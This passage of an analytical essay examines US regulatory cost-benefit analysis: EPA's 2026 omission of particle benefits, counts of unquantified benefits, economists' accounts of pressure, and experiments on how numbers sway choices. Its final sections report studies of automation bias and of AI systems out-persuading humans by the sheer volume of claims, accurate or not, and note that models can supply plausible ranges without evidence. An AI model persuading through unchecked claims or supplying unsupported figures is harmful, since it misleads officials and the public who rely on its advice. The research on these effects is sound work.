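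Holmstead may be right about rules whose outcome the administration has already settled. But the mercury rule shows how much EPA's decision to stop pricing particles could matter in a closer case. The rule had net benefits of at least $27 billion a year when particles were counted. Without them, it has a net cost of about $9.2 billion, because the only other priced benefits are about $360 million a year from lower carbon dioxide emissions and a small gain in some children's future earnings. EPA could once leave mercury, acid gases and damage to wildlife unpriced because the particle benefits exceeded the rule's cost, but the benefits it still prices are much smaller than that cost.

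### The argument over trillions

The vehicle rules show the effect on a much larger scale. In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and repealed the car and truck emission standards that depended on it. Officials said this would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion.

*EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (2026), from the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, reports that the $1.3 trillion includes only what manufacturers and drivers would no longer have to spend on cleaner vehicles and chargers up to 2055. It doesn't subtract the extra fuel and maintenance drivers would pay for. EPA's impact analysis does include those costs, in four scenarios. In the scenario that uses the government's central forecast of fuel prices, the repeal leaves Americans $180 billion worse off, even with climate and health effects set at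 zero. Most of the other scenarios show a net saving. They assume cheaper fuel, or count only the first two and a half years of a car's fuel savings, or both.

Economists disagree about how to count fuel savings. Car buyers seem willing to pay for only about two and a half years of better mileage. They may be making a mistake, in which case the later savings are a benefit of the standards. Or they may dislike something about efficient cars, such as weaker acceleration, enough to cancel out those savings. In half of its scenarios, EPA assumed that dislike fully explained buyers' unwillingness to pay for the later savings, and said it was setting outer limits for the estimate.

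Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), a series of blog posts, used a model of the car market to estimate the dislike at $114 billion, compared with the $665 billion implied by EPA's assumption. In this model the repeal raises manufacturers' profits by $864 billion, leaves car buyers $170 billion worse off and does $1.4 trillion of climate damage, for a net loss of about $710 billion. A reader who rejects the climate figure, as the administration does, would see a net gain, but it would go to manufacturers instead of drivers.

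The September 2026 repeal of most carbon limits on power plants has followed the same pattern. EPA claims more than $300 billion in savings (Jones 2026, *EPA carbon repeal and public health risks*). A later post in the series by Resources for the Future estimates that the lost health benefits alone are more than double those savings, and that the power-plant and vehicle rollbacks, including some that EPA has only proposed, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. Both EPA's savings and these health estimates are forecasts, and the health estimates depend on how much electricity data centers use and which plants supply it.

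Outside groups have started to estimate the benefits that agencies omit. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University now keeps a public tally of what agencies have left out when repealing rules. It puts the total at $153 billion and nearly 3,300 lives a year, according to E&E News' *Think tank flips the script on Trump EPA's economic analyses*. The work of estimating benefits has moved from the agency to its opponents. This is harder for opponents without a research institute, though it is probably easiest for well-studied pollutants like fine particles.

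Farber, in Legal Planet's *Is this the end of cost-benefit analysis* (2026), suggests that EPA's change may amount to a "stealth repeal" of Reagan's original order, since an analysis without benefits can't restrain or guide anyone. He also thinks the administration is avoiding a test that its repeals would fail, though this is an inference about motive, and EPA's stated reasons are scientific. But in the wetlands, turbine and vehicle analyses, officials treated uncertainty as a reason to leave out benefits and not costs, which they estimated anyway.

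The missing figures matter least where the law keeps cost out of the decision. When EPA tightened the fine-particle standard in 2024, it estimated net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032 and costs of $590 million, but it could not legally base the standard on either number. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused the Trump administration's request to throw out the standard (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). In August the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Biden administration's EPA had not carried out a thorough scientific review (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

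## Surveys of the analyses and interviews with the people who wrote them

Single cases such as the arsenic limit and the mercury rule can't show how often agencies leave out a benefit. To find out, a few researchers have read every major analysis from a given period. Others have interviewed the officials who write the analyses and know what happened before publication.

### How often the figure is missing

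Masur and Posner (2016), two law professors who favour cost-benefit analysis, read all 106 major rules that agencies issued from 2010 through 2013 for *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*. They recorded whether the agency had quantified all, some or none of the benefits, and did the same for the costs. Agencies had fully quantified both in only two rules and partly quantified both in 48. Another 36 rules had a figure for costs but none for benefits, nine had a figure for benefits but none for costs, and eleven had no figures at all.

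The entrance rule would fall among the 48, even though its analysis puts no dollar value on access, so this kind of count doesn't separate trivial gaps from serious ones. Sinden tried to separate them for EPA, the agency with the most practice. She examined 45 analyses of major rules that OIRA finished reviewing between October 2002 and September 2015, excluding rules that loosened regulation. The size of an unmeasured benefit is unknown, so she relied on EPA's own description of it. In 36 of the 45 (80 percent), EPA's total left out benefits that the agency called important, significant or substantial, though in nine of these it added a hedge such as "potentially".

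An agency can easily add an adjective, and EPA has reason to play up whatever it can't put a dollar value on, so some of those gaps may be small. Sinden may also have missed some gaps. In one of the nine analyses she did not count, EPA added a "+B" to its total to stand for unquantified benefits.

The latest figures are in OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025). Of the 30 major rules of fiscal 2023 that did more than move money between groups, agencies put dollar figures on both costs and benefits for 19, on costs alone for ten and on benefits alone for one. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that 36.7 percent of the 30 "did not quantify either costs or benefits". That could be read to mean that these rules had no numbers at all, but it refers to the 11 rules that lacked one of the two figures,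 which in ten cases was the benefits. An earlier report, OMB (2023), covers the previous three years and has a much larger gap.

| Who counted | Rules | No benefit figure | No cost figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masur and Posner | 106 major rules, 2010–2013 | 47 (44%) | 20 (19%) |
| Sinden | 45 EPA rules, 2002–2015 | 3 (7%) | not counted |
| OMB (2023) | 92 rules, fiscal 2020–2022 | 58 (63%) | 3 (3%) |
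| OMB | 30 rules, fiscal 2023 | 10 (33%) | 1 (3%) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since OMB's counts here include only rules with at least one dollar figure. But wherever someone counted both sides, agencies left out benefits more than twice as often as costs. The pattern is old. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley scored 74 EPA analyses from 1982 to 1999, and found a best estimate of total costs in 65 percent of them and of total benefits in 22 percent, according to Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*

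Surveys of regulatory analyses differ in how they treat benefits that agencies did not estimate in dollars. OMB's headline benefits for fiscal 2023, at least $30.7 billion a year in 2001 dollars, cover only the 19 rules with dollar estimates of both benefits and costs. In an earlier study of 136 rules, Hahn counted the missing benefits as zero for dozens of rules, including one that required oil tankers to have double hulls. The law professor Richard Parker objected that these benefits were plainly not zero. Hahn replied that using zero gives agencies a reason to look for estimates, and that any other figure would be arbitrary.

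Hahn's convention puts the burden of proof on the people who want the benefit. Masur and Posner think an experienced official could make a better guess than zero. They want agencies to publish such guesses and revise them as evidence comes in.

### The reasons agencies give for a blank

Agencies rarely say that a benefit has no price. In 77 of the 106 rules that Masur and Posner read, the agency blamed missing data or inadequate models. Agencies said that something could not be quantified in principle in only nine rules, and gave no reason in ten. Sinden found no EPA analysis that called a benefit intangible or incommensurable. The most common specific explanation, given in more than two-thirds of the analyses, was a lack of time or money. An agency that blames missing data accepts that a figure exists and that someone should find it, whereas the Yavapai said that their land could not be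 priced.

Six of the nine agencies that objected in principle cited the values listed in Obama's order, such as equity and human dignity. Masur and Posner suspect this was often an excuse. In 2011 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission widened the group of workers who count as disabled and can ask for adjustments at work. It expected gains in dignity, but also more productive workers and lower staff turnover. One commenter estimated these gains at $1,000 to $5,500 per worker, but the commission still gave no figure.

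That criticism is fair, since turnover costs money. But the two professors would also put a dollar value on emotional harm. When the Treasury moved federal benefits to direct deposit, it listed the "emotional costs" to people who feared the change, and the professors suggest asking those people how much money would make up for it. This might work for a switch to direct deposit. But if an agency asked disabled workers what they would pay to avoid discrimination, people could object that a right isn't for sale, and the answers would depend partly on the workers' incomes.

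Agencies may also have a motive to leave out the benefit figure. Publishing a rule that fails its own cost-benefit test invites embarrassment and a lawsuit, so officials are tempted to call benefits unquantifiable even when they aren't. But there seems to be a limit to how expensive a rule they can pass this way. The 36 rules with costs but no benefit figure cost about $150 million on average, compared with about $750 million for the 48 with partial figures for both costs and benefits. The two most expensive of the 36 carried out the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law.

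An agency seems able to defend a fairly cheap rule with a benefit described only in words, but seldom an expensive rule unless Congress has ordered it. A more innocent explanation may also apply, which is that agencies spend more on analysis when more money is at stake, and so find more numbers.

### Whether the analysis changes the rule

Hahn and Tetlock, two economists who support cost-benefit analysis, concluded in 2008 that there was little compelling evidence that it had had a large overall effect on regulation, though they could not rule one out. Part of their argument was that agencies' analyses had not noticeably improved despite years of practice. On Hahn and Dudley's scorecard of 76 yes-or-no items, EPA's analyses met an average of 30.0 up to 1990 and 30.5 afterwards.

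Scott Farrow tested the effect on decisions more directly. He examined 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991 and compared the ones the government rejected with the ones it adopted. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per death prevented. If review weeded out poor value, the gap should have been large. Final rules were no better value than proposals, and value did not improve over time, even though the last ten years came under Reagan's order. Farrow's test misses bad ideas that officials dropped before proposing them, and it covers only one kind of benefit.

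By agencies' own figures, 14 of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 had costs that exceeded their benefits. Sunstein's defence of cost-benefit analysis implies that such rules should become rarer. Masur and Posner found only four among the 48 rules with partial figures for both costs and benefits. For three of those four, the agency said a law or lawsuit had required it to act. One of the four was a rule on airline pilots' flying hours, with costs of $312.7 million and benefits of $23 million.

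This looks like good screening, but the same pattern would appear if agencies stopped pricing benefits once the total exceeded the costs. Sinden's EPA sample gives some support to the second explanation. In 15 of 33 analyses under the Clean Air Act, EPA priced only the benefits of reducing fine particles, although each rule also cut other pollutants.

The best evidence that analysis helps comes from people who did it. In 1997 Richard Morgenstern published accounts of twelve EPA rules, including the limit on lead in gasoline, by economists who had worked on them. All of them thought the analysis had improved the rule, lowering costs in all twelve cases and raising benefits in five. But they were judging their own work, and the rules were chosen because they had a story worth telling, not at random. Some also said that the analysis seldom changed how EPA framed the problem, but helped settle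 details such as how strict a limit should be. Such details can be worth billions of dollars, so an analysis can pay for itself many times over without affecting the main choice.

In *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin looked for the influence of analysis in what agencies published. They scored 45 economically significant proposals that OIRA reviewed that year. Trained readers gave each proposal 0 to 5 points on each of twelve criteria, so they could reward a thorough discussion of alternatives, where a checklist would only record that there was one. The average score was 27 out of 60. The Department of Transportation's fuel economy proposal scored highest, with 43, and one from the Social Security Administration scored lowest, with 7.

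In about 20 percent of the proposals, the agency indicated that the analysis had influenced a significant decision. In more than 40 percent, the readers found no evidence that the agency had used it. The readers could not see influence that officials exerted in private, and they may have given credit to agencies that decided first and cited the analysis afterwards. Agencies with better analyses used them more. Good analysis may persuade officials, or officials who want to use an analysis may ensure that it is good.

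### Analysis written after the decision

Richard Williams had spent more than 25 years as a government economist, much of it at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), when he interviewed senior economists at health, safety, environmental and homeland security agencies. For *The Influence of Regulatory Economists in Federal Health and Safety Agencies* (Williams 2008), he asked them to rate the influence of economic analysis on their agency's rules from 1 to 10. Their answers averaged about 5 and ranged from 2 to 10, and they thought the rating should be about 7.5. Williams considers Hahn and Tetlock's verdict premature because outsiders can't see what economists change in internal meetings.

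His interviews also contain much of the best evidence that analysis often comes too late. One economist said the agency had already made its decisions and the point of the impact analysis was "just to put a nice neat packaging on it". Most interviewees acknowledged pressure to make the numbers fit, though they called it subtle. One had never seen anyone rewarded for an analysis that suggested less regulation. Williams interviewed a small group that he did not choose at random. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, published the study.

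Williams himself faced more direct pressure. In his account, the FDA wrote a seafood safety rule mainly to stop Congress from moving the seafood programme to the Department of Agriculture. He estimated that the costs would be about ten times the benefits. One Friday, managers told him not to come back to work unless he agreed to change the figures. He gave in and let the programme office supply lower costs, but kept his own estimate in the document as an upper bound. For the benefits, senior managers had two scientists estimate that the rule would prevent half of all illnesses from seafood, a reduction that did not occur.

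This account is one man's memory of a dispute he lost, though it doesn't flatter him. By his account, the agency wanted to keep a programme. Impact analyses don't count that as a benefit, so the FDA published a reason it could defend, the number of illnesses prevented.

Jerry Ellig later interviewed 15 senior economists and 10 other senior officials, and heard similar things. *Better economic analysis can reduce regulators' litigation risks* (Ellig 2019) reports that one of them said economists sometimes work "backward" from the direction the agency wants to take. They may then feel they have to invent alternatives that nobody seriously considered. Of the 45 EPA analyses that Sinden coded, 18 estimated the costs and benefits of only the rule EPA issued, not of any alternative. Readers can learn from such an analysis whether the rule is better than nothing, but not whether a stricter or looser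 one would be better still.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, criticizes EPA's analysis of its 2005 Clean Air Interstate Rule as advocacy for the rule, which limited power plant pollution that drifts across state lines. The economist Nathaniel Keohane called the same analysis "essentially an up-or-down assessment of the final rule versus the status quo". An analysis written as advocacy can still be accurate, but readers learn little from it about the options the agency rejected.

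Williams thinks it matters where in an agency economists work. One of his interviewees worked in the same part of the agency as the people who build the case for its rules, and said it would be easier to object from somewhere else. Several had managers who weren't economists, and some of those managers saw the analysis as a formality on the way to OMB. Most of the economists who did not complain of pressure worked at agencies required to consider economics by statute, not just by executive order.

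A separate office does not seem to be enough to give economists influence. Congress gave one such office, at the Department of Agriculture, the power to send back rules with poor analysis, but Williams names that law as the exception among laws that otherwise appear to have increased economists' influence. With so few agencies, it is hard to separate the effect of an office's position from that of the statute or the agency's mission.

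### Who can argue with the analysis

Supporters of the mandate often say that a published analysis lets the public check the agency's reasoning. Stuart Shapiro, who had reviewed the record of required analysis in his 2016 book *Analysis and Public Policy*, put this claim to 48 analysts, including economists, risk assessors and people who assess environmental impacts. In *Can Analysis of Policy Decisions Spur Participation?* (2018), he concludes that the results have been very uneven. Analysis sometimes drew useful comments, but in other cases its length and complexity may have put people off. Decision-makers also ignored some huge letter-writing campaigns.

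This has mattered more since *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, because an agency now risks having its rule struck down if it ignores a commenter's data or method. That gives a trade association's spreadsheet an advantage over ten thousand letters saying that the side door is humiliating, which contain no data or method.

Shapiro recommends simpler analysis, published earlier, and wider use of panels like the ones he studied at OSHA, where small business owners evaluate a proposed rule. The panels draw on practical experience that economists lack. But their members would have to pay for the rule, so an agency that used such panels for the entrance rule would need to invite wheelchair users as well as owners.

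### What a good analysis is worth in court

Agencies hope that analysis will help them defend a rule, whether or not it affects the decision. Among the officials Ellig interviewed who saw an effect, most thought a good analysis helps to show that a rule isn't arbitrary, and many thought a poor one could cause the rule to fail. Others doubted that analysis mattered much. One expected lawsuits regardless, because any rule harms someone's interests.

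Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, tested this on 126 economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013 and later finalized, leaving out spending programmes. They took quality scores from Ellig and McLaughlin's project, then searched a legal database for rules that a court had struck down in whole or in part, and found 23. Better analysis was associated with a lower risk of losing in court, but only for the 53 rules where the agency had explained how it used the analysis. In that group, a poor analysis seemed to raise the risk. Quality made no difference where the agency gave no explanation.

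So an agency with a weak analysis may be safer saying little about it, which is an odd incentive for a policy meant to make agencies explain themselves. But the evidence is only a correlation from 23 defeats, and the researchers counted defeats on any ground, including grounds unrelated to economics. Agencies that explain their use of an analysis may also work under statutes that lead to closer review.

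Ellig reports, from work with Reeve Bull, that judges overturned the rule in 10 of the 12 appeals where they examined the economic analysis in depth, and upheld it in 13 of the 15 where they barely looked at it. Close reading may expose errors, or judges who have already decided to strike down a rule may write more about its flaws. When judges looked closely and ruled against the agency, they sided with challengers who wanted more regulation as often as with those who wanted less, so judicial scrutiny of economics doesn't seem to favour industry automatically.

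Bull and Ellig also found that agencies write more thorough analyses when the statute requires them to weigh costs and benefits, or when an appeals court has already examined their analysis of a similar rule. Porter's theory predicts this, since he thinks officials calculate more carefully when they expect an attack.

### Different reasons for the same choices

Agencies spent about $700,000 on an average major analysis, according to a 1990s estimate, and they argue over these analyses with the White House and in court. Yet researchers can barely detect an effect on what agencies decide. This may be because the mandate changes the reasons officials can give more often than it changes their choices. The FDA, for example, would probably have issued its seafood rule without the mandate, but it needed a count of illnesses to defend the rule.

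The reasons EPA gives for leaving values blank fit this explanation. It almost always says that it lacks data, and in Sinden's sample it never says that the dollar is the wrong unit. Officials may believe that a lake or a front door can't be valued in dollars, but OIRA has no standard response to that belief, as it does to missing data.

A change in the reasons can still change some choices by stopping rules that would be hard to defend. Heinzerling, writing about her time at EPA, says OIRA's review makes the agency's staff "deeply wary" of rules that cost much more than their priced benefits. Sunstein agrees that an agency is unlikely to go ahead with such a rule. Their agreement is more convincing because they disagree about nearly everything else here. Hahn and Tetlock suggest that deterrence could be the most important effect, and it would not show up in most statistical studies. They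 mean the deterrence of bad rules, but officials could abandon a good rule with unpriced benefits in the same way.

There is also evidence against a strong version of the explanation. In 73 of the 126 rules that Carrigan and colleagues studied, the agency did not explain how the analysis had affected its decision. It must have justified those rules publicly on other grounds, such as the words of its statute. Many agencies seem to publish the analysis but base their arguments on the law.

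None of these studies can show that the mandate changed agencies' reasons, because all but Farrow's cover only rules made under it, and Farrow measured value for money. EPA's staff may never have called a benefit priceless before 1981 either. To find out, researchers would have to read the published justifications of rules from well before 1981 onward and sort the reasons into kinds, such as rights, safety, feasibility and net benefit, without knowing which rules came after the order. They should probably start in about 1960, since Berman thinks economists had changed officials' habits before Reagan's order.

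They would also need a comparison group of agencies that the mandate did not cover. The independent agencies stayed outside OIRA's review until 2025, so researchers could check whether arguments from rights or dignity declined faster at the agencies under review. The comparison is imperfect, since many independent agencies regulate finance or communications, and some of their statutes include economic tests. Researchers could also compare the independent agencies before and after review was extended to them in 2025, but its effects would be hard to separate from those of the cost budget, which arrived in the same year. Many states have also adopted some form of cost-benefit review, and if they did so at different times, researchers could compare early adopters with late ones.

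To learn whether the analysis changed agencies' choices, researchers would need internal drafts and lists of abandoned proposals, which agencies seldom release. They could already run a smaller test at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. When Congress relaxed the commission's duty to compare costs and benefits, it stopped doing the analysis because it expected to issue rules faster without it, according to a 2019 study that Carrigan and colleagues cite. This suggests the commission had not found the analysis very useful for making decisions. Researchers could compare the reasons it published before and after the change to see whether it also began to argue differently.

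## Experiments on how people weigh numbers and advice from AI

Researchers seldom get a clean comparison from real rules, because an agency doesn't publish the same rule with and without a dollar value for dignity. The two wetlands analyses came close, but a different administration wrote the second one. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same choice and change only which part has a number. They can also test whether people trust advice more when it comes from a machine. Most participants so far have been members of the public, deciding alone and with little at stake.

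### The same choice with the number in a different place

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments, registered in advance, with more than 23,000 people. Participants usually chose between two options, each better on one feature. Half of them saw one feature as a number and the other as a word, a row of symbols or a bar. For the other half, the researchers swapped the formats. If the format had no effect, both halves should have made similar choices.

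In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between the Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 a night and had five stars, and the Hotel Milton, which cost $100 and had three. One group saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. The other saw the ratings as 5.0 and 3.0 and the prices as rows of cash symbols, each worth about $100. The Luxe was the choice of 51.6 percent of those who saw the ratings as numbers and 33.0 percent of those who saw the prices as numbers. The researchers call this tendency to lean towards the option that is better on the numbered feature "quantification fixation".

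Four cash symbols may feel like less than $400, so the researchers tried other formats. When they showed students' grades as letters or as percentages, which are about equally familiar, the gap was 15 points. They also told people which score each verbal description stood for, such as 5 for "excellent" and 3 for "moderate". People choosing a conference site still favoured, by 17 points, the one that was better on the numbered feature.

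The effect can also cost people money. In one experiment, participants hired a worker and earned more if that worker did well in a trivia quiz. They could see each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angle-judging game. The maths score predicted quiz performance better, but people who saw only the angles score as a number relied on it too much and earned about 6 percent less. In a representative sample of 602 Americans choosing which charity would get a real dollar, the gap was 30 points. The weakest result was a 13-point gap, just short of statistical significance, in a vote advertised on social media that drew only 236 people.

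The hotel experiment can't show which group had the distorted view. The promotion experiment solves this with two baseline groups. Its 2,000 participants imagined choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95 percent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 percent chance of staying with the firm, and the other had chances of 80 and 90 percent. One baseline group saw both features as numbers, and the other saw both as phrases such as "almost certain". The remaining participants saw one feature as a number and the other as a phrase. The researchers told everyone which percentage each phrase meant.

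| Shown as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |

People chose in much the same way whether they saw only numbers or only words, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Their choices shifted when one feature had a number and the other didn't. Many regulatory analyses are lopsided in this way, including those for about a third of the major rules that Masur and Posner read.

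The result favours Revesz and Livermore, who want advocates to have the benefits they defend priced. If putting a number on only one side distorts a choice, adding a number to the other side should help correct it. The result is much weaker evidence on Espeland and Stevens's worry that pricing a value changes what it means, since few people mind seeing a hotel's rating or a worker's prospects as a score.

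### Why the number has this pull

Chang and colleagues think people give numbers more weight because numbers are easier to compare. It is easy to see that 90 is 20 more than 70, but judging the difference between "likely" and "highly likely" takes some thought. If they are right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose this extra weight.

They tested this with a choice between two parks a city could build. One park scored 75 out of 100 for community benefit and 25 for efficiency, and the other had the reverse. Each of the 2,000 participants saw one feature as a number and the other as a bar. Half of them saw easy numbers, and half saw the same scores as 51/68 and 23/92. With easy numbers, 84.1 percent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0 percent chose it when efficiency was. With awkward numbers, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 percent, so the advantage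 of the feature shown as a number disappeared and, if anything, reversed.

Describing a feature with a number did not make it seem more important, which counts against the rival explanation that people take a number as a sign of importance because they assume nobody would measure something trivial. The researchers showed 500 people a blank template for describing restaurants, with either the cost or the travel time as a number, and asked which mattered more. The share choosing cost was 72.4 percent when cost was the number and 76.4 percent when travel time was.

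This test may not settle the question for regulation. Nobody in particular designed the restaurant template, whereas a president has ordered agencies to quantify whatever they can, so a reader who finds a blank in an official table might reasonably guess that the missing effect is small.

People who were better at arithmetic were not detectably less susceptible. Those who said they were comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, and each step up a six-point comfort scale widened the gap by about 10 percentage points. Other research has found that people with more mathematical skill rely more on numbers when making decisions, so the role of skill is probably still unsettled. Either finding gives reason to doubt that expert readers will correct the distortion. The economists who review rules are presumably very comfortable with numbers, although they also know better than most people what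 a table leaves out.

### Dollars beside words

A reader of the entrance analysis can easily subtract $39 million from $50 million but can't do the same with "a substantial gain in dignity". This makes it psychologically plausible, regardless of anyone's politics, that agencies give less weight to benefits they choose not to price, as Cecot claims.

An official usually has to say yes or no to a single proposal, unlike a tourist choosing between two hotels. *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* describes an experiment on this case, in which each person saw one hotel and decided whether to book it. When the Luxe's rating was given as a number, 72.4 percent would book it, but only 40.2 percent would when its price was given as a number instead. The format made little difference for the Milton. In that experiment, putting the price but not the quality in numbers hurt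 only the expensive hotel. The entrance rule is in the same position, since its cost is in dollars and its main benefit is in words.

In the experiments, the words and symbols carried nearly the same information as the numbers, whereas in an impact analysis the words usually stand in for a figure that nobody has. An official who discounts "substantial" may therefore be reacting sensibly to not knowing the figure. The experiments show a distortion on top of any sensible discount, so they don't measure how much of an official's reluctance is a mistake.

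The other difference is that regulatory analysis can price things that people object morally to pricing. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect might shrink or reverse where scoring something feels distasteful, as in choosing a partner or making an ethical trade-off. Someone who shares Heinzerling's view of pricing rape might give a dollar figure for preventing it less weight than the same benefit described in words. If so, the effect would be weakest for the values whose defenders object most strongly to pricing, and stronger for less morally charged benefits such as avoiding damage to wildlife.

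Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports the researchers' advice to stress the size of anything that can't be given a number. Break-even analysis is one way to do this, since a figure like $5.50 per person per year gives the reader something to compare. But it might backfire by moving the reader's attention from the front door to the $5.50. An experimenter could easily test this by adding a break-even line to one version of a summary table.

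### Saying how uncertain a figure is

When EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles, it said its past figures had given a false sense of precision. The obvious remedy is to publish a range, but officials may fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In the first, people read a statistic about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52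 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the range and no caveat was small enough to be chance.

Pooled results from the online experiments showed that a range lowered trust in the number slightly, while the vague sentence lowered it more than three times as much. People's views on immigration affected how far they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to a range. On the BBC site, readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent about equally with and without the words "between 3.7% and 4.1%".

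Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Giving a range around the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care lowered trust in the figure a little, and a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it more. The second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, is more relevant to regulators because they mostly work with forecasts. Adding a very wide range, from 371 to 1,081, to a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week did not detectably lower trust.

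Agencies often do the opposite of what these results support. They give a dollar figure for costs and write that the benefits are uncertain but potentially significant. The parallel is loose, because the experiments attached vague sentences to a number and these benefits have no number. Still, the results weaken the argument that it is better to leave an uncertain benefit unquantified than to publish a range.

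A range may not make readers more cautious, however. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not see the figure as more or less uncertain. Chang and colleagues replaced a single price of $35 with a range of $25 to $45, and the range influenced people just as strongly. A rough guess with a range around it may therefore sway a decision about as much as a solid estimate. This matters for language models, which can supply a plausible range for almost any quantity, with or without evidence.

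Some readers also react badly to ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in studies of environmental health risks, 25 to 49 percent of people saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Agencies have more reason than newspapers to worry about that minority, because a single hostile reader can take an agency to court.

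### Advice from a machine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, was a concern in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on bad advice even though other evidence contradicts it. In a regulatory analysis, an economist might not notice that the model left out a benefit, or might copy an unsupported dollar value into the table. The report finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

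*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models may make the problem worse, because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible. It also draws on older research showing that people are most likely to skip checking when they are overloaded. An OIRA reviewer with 14 days to review a repeal may well be overloaded.

Experiments on public decisions have been more reassuring. Researchers in the Netherlands gave people a prediction that a teacher would perform well or badly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants followed the prediction no more when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. But when the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency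 to accept advice that fits one's existing beliefs is called selective adherence, and it was about as strong with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

In a further experiment with Dutch civil servants, the researchers found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. But the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers thought the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants in a country without such a scandal might do worse.

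Economists inside agencies have described behavior that fits selective adherence better than automation bias. For example, the managers who disliked Richard Williams's seafood analysis turned to two scientists for the benefit estimate. Officials like these could keep asking a language model until they got an answer they liked, but they wouldn't defer to it. An experiment that gives each participant one fixed piece of advice can't detect this.

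*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares military cadets with the public on relying on AI in national security decisions. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, answered a scenario survey that some 9,000 adults in nine countries had answered in 2022. The comparison can show whether worries about the public also apply to people training for command. But chatbots became part of daily life between the two surveys, so a difference between the cadets and the public could come from military training or from experience with AI.

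### Persuasion by the number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Participants did not know which they were talking to.

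The AI systems moved opinions by 8.2 points more on a 100-point scale than ordinary people did. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Even after the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, it led by 4.1 points.

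The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

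Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is a serious limit for a political campaign, but it matters less for a rule, because an official only has to be convinced until the rule is signed, and the rule then stays in force.

The last experiment measured a decision instead of an opinion. After a conversation, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised their average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Because the sum was small and the cause was good, this is weak evidence about officials who are spending other people's money.

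Regulators do most of their arguing in writing over months, which removes the AI's advantage in speed but not in volume. An economist can check 37 claims in a month, but probably not 37 claims from each of 500 commenters. Expertise might help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

### From survey-takers to officials

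A typical participant in the experiments on numbers earned about 32 cents for two minutes' work, whereas a major rule takes years and goes through economists, lawyers, OIRA, the public and often a judge. Any of them might notice that the cost-benefit table has no figure for dignity. Officials have also made decisions that went against the total of monetized costs and benefits, as the Justice Department did over restrooms and EPA did over fish.

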